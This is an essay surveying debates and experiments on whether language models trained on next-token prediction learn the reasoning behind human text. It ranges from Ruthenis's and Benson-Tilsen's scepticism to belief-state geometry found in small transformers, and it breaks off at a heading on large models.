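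Small networks trained on only one kind of data are weak evidence about a model trained on most of the internet. But testing a model trained on Newton's work is no better, because it can repeat the inverse-square law without having discovered it.

Krishnan credits the success of next-token prediction to its having found the right generators surprisingly often, but he says the process isn't robust. He thinks chain of thought helps, because a model that has learned a wrong pattern can correct itself when it reaches a contradiction, and because its failed attempts serve as the negative examples that Gold's learner lacks. But he worries that models also learn how to reason as a set of patterns, so the same problem affects their reasoning. He illustrates this with models that couldn't work through Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. His essay on those failures dates from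 April 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the failures are weak evidence about current systems.

He asks whether a model will discover the inverse-square law "without finding a dozen more spurious laws". A fair test would need a law that nobody has written down. It would count against his view if a network trained on the data learned to use that one law in its internal calculations and applied it to cases unlike any it had seen.

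### Ruthenis on tasks and domains

Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that models may be incredibly good at one task and bad at a very similar one, even when every human who can do the first can do the second. He pictured a model's competence as separate points in the space of all possible problems, with a small neighbourhood around each. The points are problems whose solutions were in the training data. He argued that people overestimate how far models generalise because they have a poor idea of what that data contains.

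He also said that if models were intelligent in their own way, their competence would form a connected region of the space with a simple description, even if nobody had worked out its shape yet. Scattered points suggest memorization instead. His argument therefore challenges people who expect deep but alien machinery as well as people who expect human thinking.

A commenter on the essay replied that a model which predicted his writing well enough would have to run many of the same algorithms he does. Ruthenis agreed that this holds for perfect prediction, but said that otherwise memorising more facts is an easier way to lower the loss than learning how someone thinks, so training may run out of data and computing power before the model has to learn the thinking. The commenter answered that networks learn approximate addition rather than memorising every sum. GPT-3's results on three-digit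 sums support the commenter on this point, but addition is much simpler to learn than how to pursue a goal for months, which is what Ruthenis had in mind.

Ruthenis thought that readers also overrate models because they supply the meaning themselves. In brainstorming, for instance, the person picks out the one good suggestion and forgets the rest. Farrell describes a similar idea from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who holds that people are born expecting speech to be relevant. Until recently, all speech came from somebody who meant something by it. This is a reason to give less weight to how clever a model sounds, though it doesn't apply to problems with checkable answers.

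Many people have noticed this unevenness, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a testable version of the idea, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. On this theory, a task's rarity, as distinct from its difficulty, should predict failure better for models than for people. One test could compare chess with "chmess", a version with slightly altered rules. The theory would be wrong if, among equally hard tasks, models did no worse than people on the rare ones.

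The theory depends heavily on what "sufficiently similar" means. Almost none of the long random sums that Bie and colleagues set can have been in any training text, yet models got many right. Their mistakes clustered at awkward carries, so they seem to come from the difficulty of the sums rather than their rarity. A defender could say that other sums in the training text are similar enough, but then "similar" covers anything that one general procedure can solve, and the theory no longer conflicts with any rival view.

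People also judge how similar two tasks are by how similar they are for people. Counting the r's in "strawberry" seems no harder than spelling it, but a model receives the word as one or more tokens, not as letters. (Models were notorious for failing at this, though current ones get it right.) *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* similarly argues that employers divided work into jobs that suit people because people were the only workers available, so a model that does badly in such a job need not lack some "core of generality". These points explain some of the unevenness in what models can do, but not why a model fails on a problem that has the same format as a familiar one and differs only in its details.

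Ruthenis gave his overall forecast about an 80% chance of being right. When readers asked what would change his mind, he listed several things, including:

- models that suggest useful hypotheses in his own field, the mathematical theory of agents;
- competent people who take business ideas or research directions from models, where now it is the other way round;
- a model that plays games such as Pokémon well without training for them;
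- a good score on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a prize of a million dollars;
- agents that write a very large program for a new problem without human help.

One reader complained that this amounted to changing his mind once AI could already do everything. Ruthenis called the complaint valid, but said that in practice some subtle observation he couldn't yet name would probably persuade him before then.

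The item about the Millennium problems has partly come true. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Understanding AI reported, and in November 2026 Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis. Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics in general, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions. His remark that software agents break down on complex programs is also out of date, because models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But he had always expected the best results where answers are easy to check, so unfamiliar games and research judgement test his argument better than theorems do.

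### Benson-Tilsen on where concepts come from

Someone could accept that models generalise well and still doubt that they can form new concepts. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from being its origin, which he calls getting it "originarily". He says small children mostly learn to think about chairs for themselves and later attach the word "chair" to a concept they already have, whereas models get the concept from people who have it.

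An idea can be original in this sense without being new to the world. A student who works out a known theorem alone has originated it. So checking whether a model's output already exists isn't enough to tell whether it is original, because that depends on how the model produced it.

Demski replied that a system that only combines what people know can still work out a great deal. He borrowed the phrase "deductive closure" for everything that follows from existing knowledge. If one paper shows that every object of type A has property B, and another shows that nothing with property B can do C, then no object of type A can do C, even if nobody has read both papers. He then proposed an "inductive closure", in which you add every general rule that the known cases suggest, deduce what follows, and repeat the process with the results. As evidence that models can do the inductive part, he cited work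 by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The models could sometimes write the function's code.

Benson-Tilsen answered that those models had attached a new label to things they already understood, and hadn't formed a concept. That seems right about the experiment, since a model trained on a lot of code already has the parts that make up such a function. Demski worried that people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Their views were closer than they sounded, since Demski thought models were mostly stored knowledge with a little flexible intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen called the flexible part "tiny but nonzero".

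Demski also reported failures that seem to support the view that models learn only shallow patterns. Models explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the models often assumed what they were supposed to prove. He compared them to students who had memorised the book and skipped the exercises. He suspected that training was partly to blame, because it rewards models for giving the requested answer and not for admitting that they are stuck. These reports date from mid-2025, and the one about new theorems no longer holds in general, because models have since produced correct proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

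Such proofs don't settle the question for Benson-Tilsen, who named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. One was to come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as the ones people invent. A proof may not meet this test, because it may not need any new concepts. Another was to do insightful science on their own. The third was to match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data, though he later thought the figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

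The prediction about data is the most useful test, because nobody has to judge what counts as insight. He had in mind about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. Someone who reads a book a week from the age of 10 reads about 1,560 by then. Ten times that, at perhaps 130,000 tokens a book, is about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. He said these models had matched GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was much worse than current models. Demski answered that he had once expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible on so little data, and that a better-funded attempt might go further. By the end of the debate, however, he had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would start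 rapidly improving itself before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

Demski thought a likely crux was whether the important parts of human thinking are adequately represented in the training data and in what near-term models can learn. Benson-Tilsen thought the data leaves most of them out. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they think, but nearly all publish only the finished argument, without the false starts or the many small ideas they dropped almost before noticing them. Benson-Tilsen added that people couldn't write most of this down even if they tried, because they have no access to it. Demski agreed that a much larger model wouldn't predict authors by simulating their brains, but he expected further progress of the same kind to recover enough of what they leave out.

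Training on problems whose answers can be checked partly avoids this difficulty. A model that writes out its attempts produces its own false starts, and the training favours ways of searching that lead to right answers. But a model that learns to make discoveries this way learns largely from its own attempts rather than from human text.

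## The case that text carries the thinking that produced it

Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how much human thinking the training data contains. People who believe it contains a great deal usually rely on an argument with three steps:

1. Thinking causes text. What people write depends on what they know, what they want and what they have worked out.
2. Different thinking leaves different text.
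3. A predictor can therefore improve by representing the thinking, and training rewards every improvement. If the predictor keeps getting better, it will end up representing much of the thinking.

The first step mostly holds, since people wrote nearly everything that GPT-3 trained on. The second holds less generally. The line "478 + 256 = 734" looks the same whether the writer carried the ones or used a calculator, so representing the writer's method doesn't help predict that line. The difference only appears over many sums, because a person who forgets to carry writes 624 and a calculator never does. The third step gives a reason to expect that representing the thinking would improve prediction to some extent. A particular network may still be unable to learn to do this, or may learn something easier that improves prediction just as much, as Ruthenis said of memorising more facts.

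### Ngo's continuum and Yudkowsky's answer

Ngo used a version of this argument against Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3. In a document he shared on 25 September 2021, he wrote that there is "a continuous spectrum between pattern-memorisation and general intelligence". He thought that to keep memorising more patterns, a system must start to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts of a pattern from others. If the patterns come from the real world, he thought, the system gradually builds a world model.

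Train timetables show how this might work. You could learn one timetable by rote, but if you had to learn a hundred, it would be easier to notice that trains leave every 20 minutes and take four minutes between most stations, and memorise only the exceptions. You could then make a decent guess at a timetable you had never seen.

Yudkowsky wrote "Correct" beside the sentence about memorising more and more patterns. He added that you can believe this and still doubt that networks like GPT-3 will keep going deeper until they match people, who get their depth from fewer patterns. Earlier types of network learned shallow patterns but had trouble with deeper ones. Transformers, the design GPT-3 uses, then learned deeper patterns from much the same kind of data, which suggests that the limit can lie in the network rather than in the text.

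Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that memorising pushes a network towards abstraction, but disagreed about how far a network like GPT-3 would get. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that humans had crossed a threshold. Ngo doubted that human thinking had changed so sharply, because our brains are so similar to those of chimpanzees and the two species diverged fairly recently. He attributed the differences between them to humans' bigger brains, small adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture to grow up in. Because AI learns from human culture from the start, he didn't expect culture to produce a late jump.

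Yudkowsky again declined to say what GPT-like networks lacked, which makes his answer hard to assess. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared, so their success supports his position less than it would have if he had predicted it in advance. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because Yudkowsky commented on the same document that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of one before the world ends.

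### Sutskever and Cannell

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied the argument to the whole world that people write about. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that a network which learns the statistics of text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He called text a projection of the world, so you can work out a good deal about the world from it, much as you can about an object from its shadow. He argued that the better the network predicts, the more detail it recovers about people, their motives and their situations.

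Sutskever based his argument on compression. A good predictor can compress a text by storing only corrections to its predictions. He argued that to compress data very well, you have to find all the regularities hidden in it. He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and is about to name the criminal. To predict the name, you have to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

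In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas "could be deduced from next-token prediction". He thought a good enough predictor might even guess what someone with far greater mental ability than any real person would do. This part of his case is weaker, because the pretraining data contains no text by such a person to check the guess against.

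Sutskever later put more weight on what models fail to learn. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training data as the world "as projected by people onto text". But he said that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of that data, knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career.

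Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, compared pretraining to distillation, a technique engineers use to copy a network whose parameters they can't see. They collect many of its inputs and outputs, then train a second network on them until it behaves like the first. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argued that people's writing is likewise the output of human brains, so training a network on the internet partly distils human minds. He said this view had correctly predicted that models would share our biases and quirks. For instance, they are susceptible to flattery and struggle to multiply large numbers.

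The comparison with distillation is inexact. Engineers who distil a network know exactly which input led to which output. Internet text gives a model what someone wrote, and sometimes the message they were answering, but not what they remembered or saw as they wrote. Cannell's claim allows for this gap, since he said "partially". Shared mistakes are also only modest evidence of shared thinking, because a model can pick up a common human mistake by reading it often, and because a model and a person can be bad at multiplication for different reasons.

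These three versions of the argument support different conclusions. Ngo argues that models will learn general procedures (question a), and Cannell argues that those procedures will be partly human (question b). Sutskever hopes that a predictor could imagine a wiser person than any who exists, which concerns question (c). Someone could accept Ngo's argument and reject the other two.

### Working out who is writing

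Andreas (2022) made a narrower, more testable claim in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that models sometimes infer a rough, partial picture of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and use it to predict what comes next.

His simplest example is an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article lists ten statements its author believes, with no label for the author's type.

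Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. If the first statement you read comes from set A, the author can't be B-type. An A-type author always picks from set A and an O-type author does so half the time, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the author is A-type. Each further statement from set A doubles the odds. After five statements in total, they are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

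Keeping track of the author improves prediction. Half the statements in the encyclopedia come from each set, so a predictor that ignored the author would always give set A a 50% chance. After those five statements, a predictor that tracked the author could give set A a 98.5% chance, which is 32/33 plus half of the remaining 1/33. Its average surprise about which set comes next would fall from 1 bit, the surprise of a coin toss, to about 0.11 bits. Training rewards the network for that reduction, even though nobody has told it that there are types of author. The same reasoning applies to much more complicated hidden processes that generate text.

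Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Using a simple statistical tool, he then predicted the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth statement, and was right 98% of the time. If the sets are as described above, nobody could do better, because one O-type author in 16 will pick all five statements from the same set by chance. He could also control which type of article the network produced. When he started it with the average internal state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

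Real text gave similar but less clean results. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. Andreas reports that a single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers forced the unit's value up or down, the network wrote praise or complaints. Sutskever told Huang that this result had greatly influenced OpenAI's thinking before GPT-1.

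Andreas's evidence about goals comes from questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. A model got about 38% right with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt included information about the facts in question. The model must have been able to answer more of the questions correctly than it usually did, and its accuracy depended on who seemed to be writing.

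But the same generation of models failed to keep a writer consistent. When Andreas had a version of GPT-3 continue a sentence by someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, it wrote that she always made it for them when they were a child. He also pointed out that planning can require a search of any length, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that can infer that a writer is a physicist may still be unable to work out what the physicist would. His examples are good evidence that models learn beliefs, attitudes and goals from text, but much weaker evidence that they learn reasoning.

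### Thoughts that people don't put into words

One objection to the whole argument is that much of our thinking doesn't happen in language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that some people with severe language loss after a brain injury can still reason well, while other people speak fluently although their reasoning is impaired. In MIT News' *What is language for*, Fedorenko adds that the brain's language-processing machinery is not really engaged when people think.

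The evidence is mixed. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* that patients with worse language loss also did much worse on complex reasoning tests, including Raven's Matrices, a puzzle test that uses patterns instead of words. This could mean that people use language to reason, or only that larger injuries damage more of the brain. A patient who reasons well with hardly any language is stronger evidence, and suggests that reasoning doesn't require language, though language may still help. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her colleagues went too far, and that we might think about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it.

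Even if Fedorenko and her colleagues are entirely right, the argument from text still stands, because it requires that thinking affects what people write, not that people think in words. Someone who gives you directions to the station may be picturing a map that she never describes. With directions from thousands of people in the same town, you could draw most of the map. When a reader objected that language only expresses thought, Cannell similarly answered that networks can learn the structure of a three-dimensional world from flat images.

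The objection is stronger for thinking that has little effect on text. Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear. Someone who read only his puzzle answers might not have noticed anything missing. Sutskever thought a model might be able to learn whatever the man had lost from pretraining, but said it wasn't obvious.

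The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks language matters more to thought than Fedorenko and her colleagues do, and he bases his case on AI. In *Language and Thought* (2024), he argues that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained on a great deal of language. Systems that play games or recognise faces can be excellent, but only at those tasks. He attributes this to how much language leaves out. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft, which also shows the thief's jacket and the colour of the wall, takes about 12 million. Language lets people record only what they care about, so a model predicting text has far fewer possibilities to consider.

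If this is right, text carries the results of one important kind of thinking, because its writers have already decided which things to name and which details to drop. Rothschild says models receive these abstractions, "in a sense, pre-made". This helps explain why models learn so much from text, but it also gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's claim that models get concepts from people without learning how to form them. Rothschild thinks what models do is "doubtless profoundly different" from what people do when they speak and write.

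He also said what would prove him wrong, such as a system that learned from video without any language and then reasoned well about causes, people and numbers. In a May 2026 note, he wrote that reasoning models support his conclusions. He thought newer systems that learn from video would need discussion but wouldn't change the basic argument.

### Missing drafts

Even thinking done in words is often left out of the published text. *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, points out that models read the Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Arthur Conan Doyle worked out the plots. They see finished programs without the debugging. A textbook author may stop mid-chapter, realise that an idea should have come earlier, and change the outline, but none of this appears in the published book.

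The essay compares this to teaching long multiplication by showing children only the answers. GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. But the web contains many explanations of long multiplication, worked solutions, records of changes to programs, and forum threads in which people try things that don't work. The method probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 had to answer without writing out the steps, and most people couldn't multiply those numbers that way either.

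A finished text can also reveal some of the planning behind it. If a clue in chapter two matters in chapter twenty, the author knew where the story was going, and a model can predict the text better by representing that plan. False starts are harder to infer from the text. If an author tried three endings and deleted two, the finished book may contain no trace of the deleted ones.

*Process vs. Product* also describes a Google tool that trained on the sequence of edits programmers made, while other tools had trained on finished code. Starting from a blank file, it wrote a bare working program and then added features one at a time, much as a programmer would. The essay concludes that AI would need to train on the process of doing complex tasks, either by watching people or by trial and error. It says models probably wouldn't learn to talk themselves through such tasks without training for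 it. Models have since learned to do this with the help of post-training, which fits the essay's argument fairly well.

### How much training rewards reasoning

Even when reasoning affects the text, it may affect very few words. *Process vs. Product* cites a Microsoft researcher's estimate that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. Most of the feedback in training therefore concerns word choice, tone and style.

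Sutskever's detective novel example is an extreme case. If there are ten equally likely suspects, solving the crime reduces a reader's surprise at the culprit's name by at most 3.3 bits, a tiny part of the total for a book of 100,000 words. Understanding the plot would also help the reader predict other words, such as how the guilty person reacts to a question, but the overall improvement in prediction is still small.

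Proponents argue that a model eventually runs out of things to learn about style. Nobody can be sure whether a writer is about to put "big" or "large", so once a model knows how often people choose each, it can't do much better. It can still improve on words that depend on reasoning. Suppose one word in 25 is of this kind. A model that can do the reasoning gives the right word a probability of 80%, and a weaker model gives it 10%. The better model's loss is then 3 bits lower on each of those words, or 0.12 bits per word averaged over the whole text. Small differences in average loss can matter a lot, as they did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

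This reply suggests that a model learns to reason late in training and needs a great deal of text to do so, because it learns easier things first. It may still never learn to reason, since it may go on memorising obscure facts instead.

### Filling in the missing thoughts

If finished text leaves out most of the thinking behind it, restoring some of that thinking should make the text easier to learn from. Ruan, Band and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025). They treat a text as the compressed result of a much longer train of thought, and suggest that this may be why models need so much more text than people do. A person reading a research paper tries to reconstruct the thinking behind it, whereas a model in ordinary pretraining gets only the paper.

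The researchers started with TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, which they split into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning steps that the author had left unstated. They then trained TinyLlama on the passages and these thoughts together. They put the thought first in some examples, to teach the model to write from it, and the passage first in others, to teach it to infer the thought.

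For comparison, they trained other copies of TinyLlama on the original pages repeatedly, on a much larger set of pages without repeats, and on paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini that included the reasoning. They trained every copy for about 8 billion tokens, then tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| What the model trained on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
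| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning worked in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Web pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained with inferred thoughts did more than twice as well as the one trained on about 17 times as many different web pages. This result supports the idea that much useful thinking lies behind mathematical text and that a model can reconstruct something like it. It also supports the critics' view, because ordinary prediction recovered so little of that thinking from the pages.

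Much of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini, which was already far better at mathematics than TinyLlama. Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, so that TinyLlama read the same reasoning but not next to the text it explained. Its score fell to 20.2% on GSM8K but only to 22.4% on MATH. So for the competition problems in MATH, most of the benefit came from reading the reasoning, even when it was separated from the text it explained.

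A second experiment relied much less on the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for 240 million tokens of text to get TinyLlama started. After that, TinyLlama wrote its own thoughts for a separate set of 1.92 billion tokens. It produced four candidates for each passage, and the researchers' program picked one at random, with chances proportional to this weight:

*p*(thought) × *p*(passage given thought) ÷ *q*(thought given passage)

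The first two terms favour thoughts that are simple and that make the passage easy to predict. The third is how likely the model is to generate a thought given the passage, and dividing by it keeps obvious thoughts from being chosen just because the model generates them most often. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used it to write better ones, and repeated the process.

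Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, though models given extra training on similar problems still improved in the fourth. The resulting models beat copies trained for the same amount on the plain text. So a model can learn more from a text by inferring the thinking behind it, even when no stronger model supplies the thoughts for that text. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly mathematical pages. Scores on GSM8K also fell over the rounds unless the models had extra training for that test.

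The thoughts in these experiments are also unlike real drafts. Ruan and colleagues describe the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote as "consistent and clean", and their examples read like extra explanations in a textbook. The thoughts supply steps that the author skipped, but not the attempts that the author gave up on, such as a novelist's discarded endings or a mathematician's abandoned approach. A clean derivation can make a line of mathematics easy to predict even if its author first found the result by trial and error.

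## What accurate prediction requires a model to learn

The argument that text carries its authors' thinking depends on the assumption that better prediction requires a better grasp of whatever produced the text. We can't check this exactly for human writing because we can't write down the process behind it. But if a simple enough machine produces the text, we can calculate how well each kind of predictor would do and what a perfect one would have to keep track of.

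### A machine that prints 0, 1 and a coin flip

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin flip, and repeats. Part of its output might be 011010010011. Suppose you know how the machine works but start reading at a random point, so you don't know where it is in its cycle. Before each symbol, you have to say how likely a 0 and a 1 are.

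If you gave the actual symbol a probability *q*, your surprise is log₂(1/*q*) bits. That is 0 bits if you were certain of the symbol, 1 bit if you gave it 50%, and 2 bits if you gave it 25%. Your loss, or cross-entropy, is your average surprise.

The crudest method is to count symbols. Half of the output is 0s and half is 1s, so you assign each a probability of 50% every time, and your loss is 1 bit per symbol.

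Looking at the previous symbol helps a little. Two-thirds of the 0s are fixed, and a 1 always follows them. The rest are coin flips, and a 0 always follows them. So the probability of a 1 after a 0 is 2/3. Similar arithmetic shows that the probability of a 0 after a 1 is also 2/3. Predicting with these probabilities gives an average loss of 2/3 × log₂(3/2) + 1/3 × log₂(3), or about 0.918 bits.

The last two symbols often reveal where the machine is:

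- 00 must be a coin flip followed by the fixed 0, so the next symbol is 1.
- 11 must be the fixed 1 followed by a coin flip, so the next symbol is 0.
- 01 must be the two fixed symbols, so a coin flip comes next.
- 10 could be the fixed 1 and a coin flip, or a coin flip and the fixed 0. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

If you see only the last two symbols, the next one carries 1 bit of uncertainty after 01 or 10 and none after 00 or 11. Since 01 and 10 each turn up a third of the time, the average is 2/3 of a bit per symbol. Seeing the symbol before 10 always settles where you are in the machine's cycle, because the last 0 in 010 must be the coin flip and the last 0 in 110 must be the fixed 0. Once you know the machine's position, you can keep count, and the only uncertainty left is the coin flip's 1 bit every three symbols.

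| What the predictor uses | Loss, bits per symbol | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Overall counts of 0s and 1s | 1 | 0.667 |
| The previous symbol | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| The last two symbols | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The last three symbols | 0.333 | 0 |
| The machine's position | 0.333 | 0 |

### The loss that no predictor can avoid

The last column of the table comes from a general rule. Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability that the next symbol is *x*, given everything so far, and *q*(*x*) for the predictor's probability. The cross-entropy weights each possible surprise by its true probability:

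*H*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*q*(*x*))

Since log(1/*q*) equals log(1/*p*) + log(*p*/*q*), you can split the sum in two:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*)) + Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*q*)

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the text itself, which depends only on how the text arises. *D*(*p*‖*q*) is the divergence of the predictor from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* matches *p* exactly. (This follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of a number *y* is at most *y* − 1.)

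For example, someone who only counts symbols gives 50% to each of the fixed symbols when the right answer is 100%. The divergence is 1 bit at those two positions out of three and zero at the coin flip, so it averages 2/3 of a bit. Adding the machine's own entropy of 1/3 of a bit gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol.

So training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, and the loss reaches its minimum only when every next-token probability is right. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model that reached the minimum would therefore also give every essay, proof and computer program the right probability.

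*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) applies the same split to language. Here *p* describes how people would continue a text, and the entropy comes from the many reasonable ways to continue it. Nobody knows how large that entropy is. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimates it for several kinds of data by extrapolation. As models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve towards a constant, which the paper treats as the entropy of the data. But this assumes that a big enough model with enough data would match the true distribution exactly. If this kind of network could never learn something about the text, the constant would also include the resulting extra loss, which would look like randomness in the text.

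### Belief states

A predictor's belief state is its set of probabilities for the hidden state of whatever is generating the text. In the coin example, the hidden state is the machine's position. (Andreas's encyclopedia works the same way, except that the type of author never changes during an article.)

You update your belief state after each symbol using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. You multiply your probability for each position the machine might have been in by the chance that it would print the symbol you saw from that position. You then move each result to the next position in the cycle and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

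You start by giving each position a probability of 1/3. If you see a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (1/3 × 1) or the coin (1/3 × 1/2), so the odds are 2 to 1 that a coin flip comes next rather than the fixed 0. If you then see another 1, the fixed 0 must come next. If you see a 0 instead, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. There are seven possible belief states: three in which you are certain of the machine's position and four that you can pass through before reaching certainty. Predicting the machine's output therefore requires tracking seven states, although the machine has only three positions.

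Two belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after it. After either 01 or 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose it is 0. The symbol after that is then certain to be 0 if you had seen 01, and 1 if you had seen 10. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict that symbol less accurately. Next-token training therefore rewards a model for keeping information that only helps with later predictions.

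Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of the limits of prediction, gives a precise version of part of Sutskever's claim about prediction and the process behind a text. If a network reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, it can predict the next token perfectly only if that memory holds all the past information relevant to any part of the future. Shai and colleagues say this consequence is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens and so don't have to summarise them as they go. Experiments were needed to find out whether transformers form belief states anyway.

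### What researchers found in small networks

For their main experiment, they used a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. Any belief state about it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on Mess3's output without giving it any information about the hidden states.

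They then calculated the correct belief state for each input and used linear regression to predict it as a weighted sum of 64 numbers in the network's last layer. The predicted points formed the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal didn't come from the fitting method, because when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

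In Mess3, though, the belief state and the odds for the next letter carry the same information. Another experiment used a machine that flips two coins and then prints 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched differences in next-symbol odds much less well (0.31). This is good evidence that the network kept information about symbols beyond the next one. The researchers found this information only when they combined the activity of all the layers, and they hadn't tested whether the network updates its belief states using anything like Bayes' rule.

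In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied Bayesian updating in transformers. Bayes' rule processes symbols one at a time, but a transformer processes them in parallel through attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens. They found that attention carries out a partial version of the update. When they adjusted the equations to account for attention's limits, the new equations predicted the network's internal patterns in detail.

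Belief states also become unmanageably large when many things are hidden at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, with nothing to show that there were five. A network could track every combination of hidden states in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately in only 10. The networks separated the processes and used about 11 dimensions. In other runs, the researchers replaced some tokens at random, which links the processes in ways that separate tracking misses. The networks were still using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. They seem to learn a low-dimensional approximation first, even when it predicts less well.

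*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to several agents that exchange information and shows that each agent's belief states are components of the belief states of the whole system. This setting is closer to human text, much of which people write in response to each other.

### What they found in large language models

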